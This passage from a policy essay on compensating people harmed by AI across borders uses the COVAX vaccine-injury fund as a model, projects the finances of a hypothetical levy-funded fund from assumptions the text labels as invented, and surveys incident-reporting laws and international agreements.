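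Gavi levied 10 cents on each dose for these countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Plans Per Dose Vaccine Levy To Fund Compensation Scheme*. Donors in effect bore the cost, since they paid for most of the doses. Insurers led by the American company Chubb provided up to another $150 million in coverage, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *$150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*.

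WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program* gives the formula for compensation:

payment = GDP per person × 12 × harm factor

The harm factor runs from 0.1 for a permanent impairment below 10% to 1.5 for one of 75% or more, and is 1 for a death. GDP per person in Ghana is about $2,400, so the family of someone who died there would receive 12 times that, or $28,800. The fund also paid $100 for each day in hospital, up to 60 days. Britain's scheme pays a flat £120,000, but only to people with at least 60% disablement.

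The University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* sets out the other rules. A claimant had to show that the vaccine was the most probable cause of the injury, and could not also sue. Under the same terms, the woman in Accra would get nothing for her two weeks in hospital if she recovered fully. With a slight permanent impairment she would get $4,280, about a fifth of her loss. That is still far more than the expected value of suing for $20,000 at a p of 2%, which is $400 before lawyers' fees.

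The difficulty was getting people to claim. COVAX delivered 1.75 billion doses, but by 31 May 2024 its compensation fund had received only 172 claims or enquiries, according to *Covid-19 Vaccine NFCS* (Gyurko, Uberti and Macleod, 2026). The drug industry's international federation gave a grant for that research. Only 23 of the 172 concerned a COVAX vaccine. The fund approved 16 of these, or 70%, according to *Comparative analysis of fourteen COVID-19 vaccine injury compensation systems* (Chu, Chang and Ho), while Britain approved under 3% of the claims it reviewed. Two similar funds, one for African Union and Caribbean countries and one for countries that UNICEF supplied, had received no claims.

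The University of Oxford's *NFCS KPI Summary* (2024) gives a British rate of 0.021 claims per 1,000 doses. At that rate, COVAX would have received almost 37,000 claims. Britain's severity rule is stricter than COVAX's, so the exclusion of temporary injuries cannot explain why COVAX received fewer. A better explanation is that people did not know they could claim, because COVAX left publicity to national governments. In Jamaica, which belonged to the African Union's fund, newspapers quoted the health minister as saying that compensation was available and, a week later, that it was not.

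Estonia shows how much the claims process matters. Its new national scheme received more claims per dose than any of the older schemes that the University of Oxford compared. The scheme had an awareness campaign, and people could apply by pressing a button on the national health website, which already held their records. An AI fund could do something similar, since a chatbot can show every user a claim form. But the form would not reach people such as Brian Hood, who are harmed by answers given to someone else.

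Decisions seem to have been fairly quick. The university compared decision times for seven schemes, including COVAX's. Britain's was the slowest, averaging 41 weeks in 2022, and the fastest took four or five months. ESIS, the company that decided the COVAX claims, belongs to Chubb, so it had a possible financial interest in rejecting them, although its approval rate gives little sign of bias.

Tran credits these international funds with rapid and predictable compensation. That may be true for the few people who applied, but the COVAX fund made only 16 payments in three years, too few to call it a success. If each payment had been $50,000, the total would have been $800,000, whereas a 10-cent levy on all the doses would have raised $175 million.

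### When would an AI fund run out?

A levy on AI revenue could finance a similar fund for people in countries where suing a developer is unrealistic. How long the money lasts depends on assumptions, and all of these are invented:

- The developers' combined revenue is $100 billion in the first year and grows by 20% a year.
- The levy is 0.1% of revenue.
- The fund accepts 2,000 claims in the first year, and the number grows by 50% a year as more people hear about it.
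- The average payment is $20,000, and handling each claim costs another $2,000.
- The fund pays claims in the year it receives them and earns no interest.

| Year | Levy raised ($ million) | Claims accepted | Cost ($ million) | Left in the fund ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 44 | 56 |
| 2 | 120 | 3,000 | 66 | 110 |
| 3 | 144 | 4,500 | 99 | 155 |
| 4 | 173 | 6,750 | 149 | 179 |
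| 5 | 207 | 10,125 | 223 | 164 |
| 6 | 249 | 15,188 | 334 | 79 |
| 7 | 299 | 22,781 | 501 | −124 |

Costs overtake income in year 5, and the fund runs out of money in year 7. A levy of 0.17% would cover that year's claims, but the rate would then have to rise by a quarter every year for as long as claims grow this much faster than revenue. A fund could do this if its rules let it set the levy according to claims, as the oil funds' rules do.

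One large accident could empty the fund sooner. If a faulty model injured 20,000 people in year 3, their claims would cost $440 million. The fund would have $155 million left after ordinary claims, enough to pay 35% of each claim. It would need insurance, as COVAX had, or the power to collect more from developers after an accident.

The opposite problem, too few claims, is as likely. If only one in a hundred of these claimants came forward, the fund would hold about $1.28 billion after seven years, and most victims would still have received nothing.

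### Would developers take less care?

A fund that compensates victims regardless of how the developer behaved could remove the developer's reason to be careful. In the chatbot example, a $2 million safeguard prevents 40 harms worth $20 million. If the developer pays a fixed levy and victims give up their right to sue, the company saves $2 million by omitting the safeguard and pays no more in compensation.

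The objection is strongest for countries with good courts. Where p is 30%, the developer would have built the safeguard, but if a flat levy replaced lawsuits, it would no longer do so. Where p is 2%, it would not have built the safeguard anyway. A fund limited to countries with weak remedies, as COVAX's was, would therefore do little damage to incentives. But it would not reduce risk offloading, because it would only pay victims afterwards.

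Charging careless companies more could change that. American workers' compensation is a no-fault system that raises many employers' premiums when more of their workers are hurt. Suppose an AI fund charged the developer half of what it paid the developer's victims. If 40% of victims claimed, the developer would bear 20% of the harm, or $4 million, and would build the safeguard. If only 10% claimed, it would bear $1 million and would not build the safeguard. So publicity affects developers' incentives as well as victims' chances of being paid.

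Even a common levy would have some deterrent effect if it rose with total claims, because there are so few frontier developers. A developer with 40% of the industry's revenue would pay 40% of any increase, including the part it had caused itself.

The fund could also pay victims and then take over their legal claims. A fund holding all 40 claims in the chatbot example could bring one $20 million suit in California. It would have to prove fault, as the victims would, but it could see from its files whether the same failure had hurt people elsewhere. Gyurko and colleagues make a similar point about vaccine schemes, which can help reveal rare side effects early.

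However, regulators had checked COVAX's vaccines before anyone received them, so the fund was not the main thing keeping manufacturers careful. Chatbots launched in the United States get no such check, which limits the comparison with vaccines.

Tran considers public funding more controversial than no-fault payment. Vaccination protects the whole community, whereas companies build AI mainly for profit, and a state-backed fund could leave taxpayers with the losses. An industry levy would meet this objection unless governments later had to bail out the fund.

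### Telling other governments

A fund can pay only people who know what harmed them. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced it two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. By September governments had agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify the states an accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention binds governments, which must get the information from their own plants.

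AI has no equivalent. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code suggests deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report certain critical incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Neither law requires a company to warn a foreign government, and Australia's proposed reporting rules would protect only Australia.

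A treaty could require developers to report incidents to their home regulator, and the regulator to tell the affected country. If OpenAI had faced a 15-day limit from 12 August, when its security team recorded the Medicare incident, Australia would have heard by 27 August instead of 10 September. A country with weaker cyber security could gain much more, since it might otherwise never find out.

The home government would have to enforce the duty to warn, which is an advantage because it has jurisdiction over the developer. But it would have to be willing to embarrass its own companies.

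### What international bodies have agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires governments that ratify it to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Those governments can choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and it largely exempts national security and research on systems not yet in use. It sets up no fund or court. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has signed the convention but not ratified it, so the convention does not bind it.

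The United Nations has created a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to regulate it, but neither can bind anybody. Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wants the organisation to do more. He thinks that at a minimum it could broker agreements on AI in areas such as health, war and food security, and that at most its work could lead to enforceable treaties. He criticises existing agreements, including the Framework Convention, for being too narrow or exclusive, or for lacking enforcement. He does not propose a compensation fund, and the UN would be a doubtful choice to run one. After its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, it used its legal immunity to defeat the victims' lawsuits, as Gyurko and colleagues recall.

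| Measure | Whom it binds | What it offers a person harmed abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conventions | Member states and, through them, plant operators | Compensation up to a cap |
| Oil pollution funds | Member states, shipowners and oil importers | Compensation up to a cap |
| COVAX fund | Its organisers and administrator, under its own rules | A lump sum for permanent injury or death |
| EU and Californian incident reporting | Developers those laws cover | Nothing directly |
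| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | A remedy under those states' laws |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Evidence and discussion |

Other proposals aim at common principles. *Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle* (2024), a draft from the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, recommends coordinating liability rules so that companies cannot look for the most lenient country. It would put more of the burden on companies that build the underlying models. The forum cannot pass rules, so each government would have to adopt these principles itself.

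Governments can also use their own contracts. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, recommends in a 2026 submission to the UN, *Input for the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee*, that states buying AI set out who is liable when an automated decision goes wrong and require systems that they can audit and maintain locally. Ghana's health ministry could go further and require a supplier to accept the jurisdiction of Ghanaian courts and carry insurance for injured patients. That would need no treaty, but it would bind only companies that wanted the contract, and would not help someone who had asked a free chatbot about her medicines.
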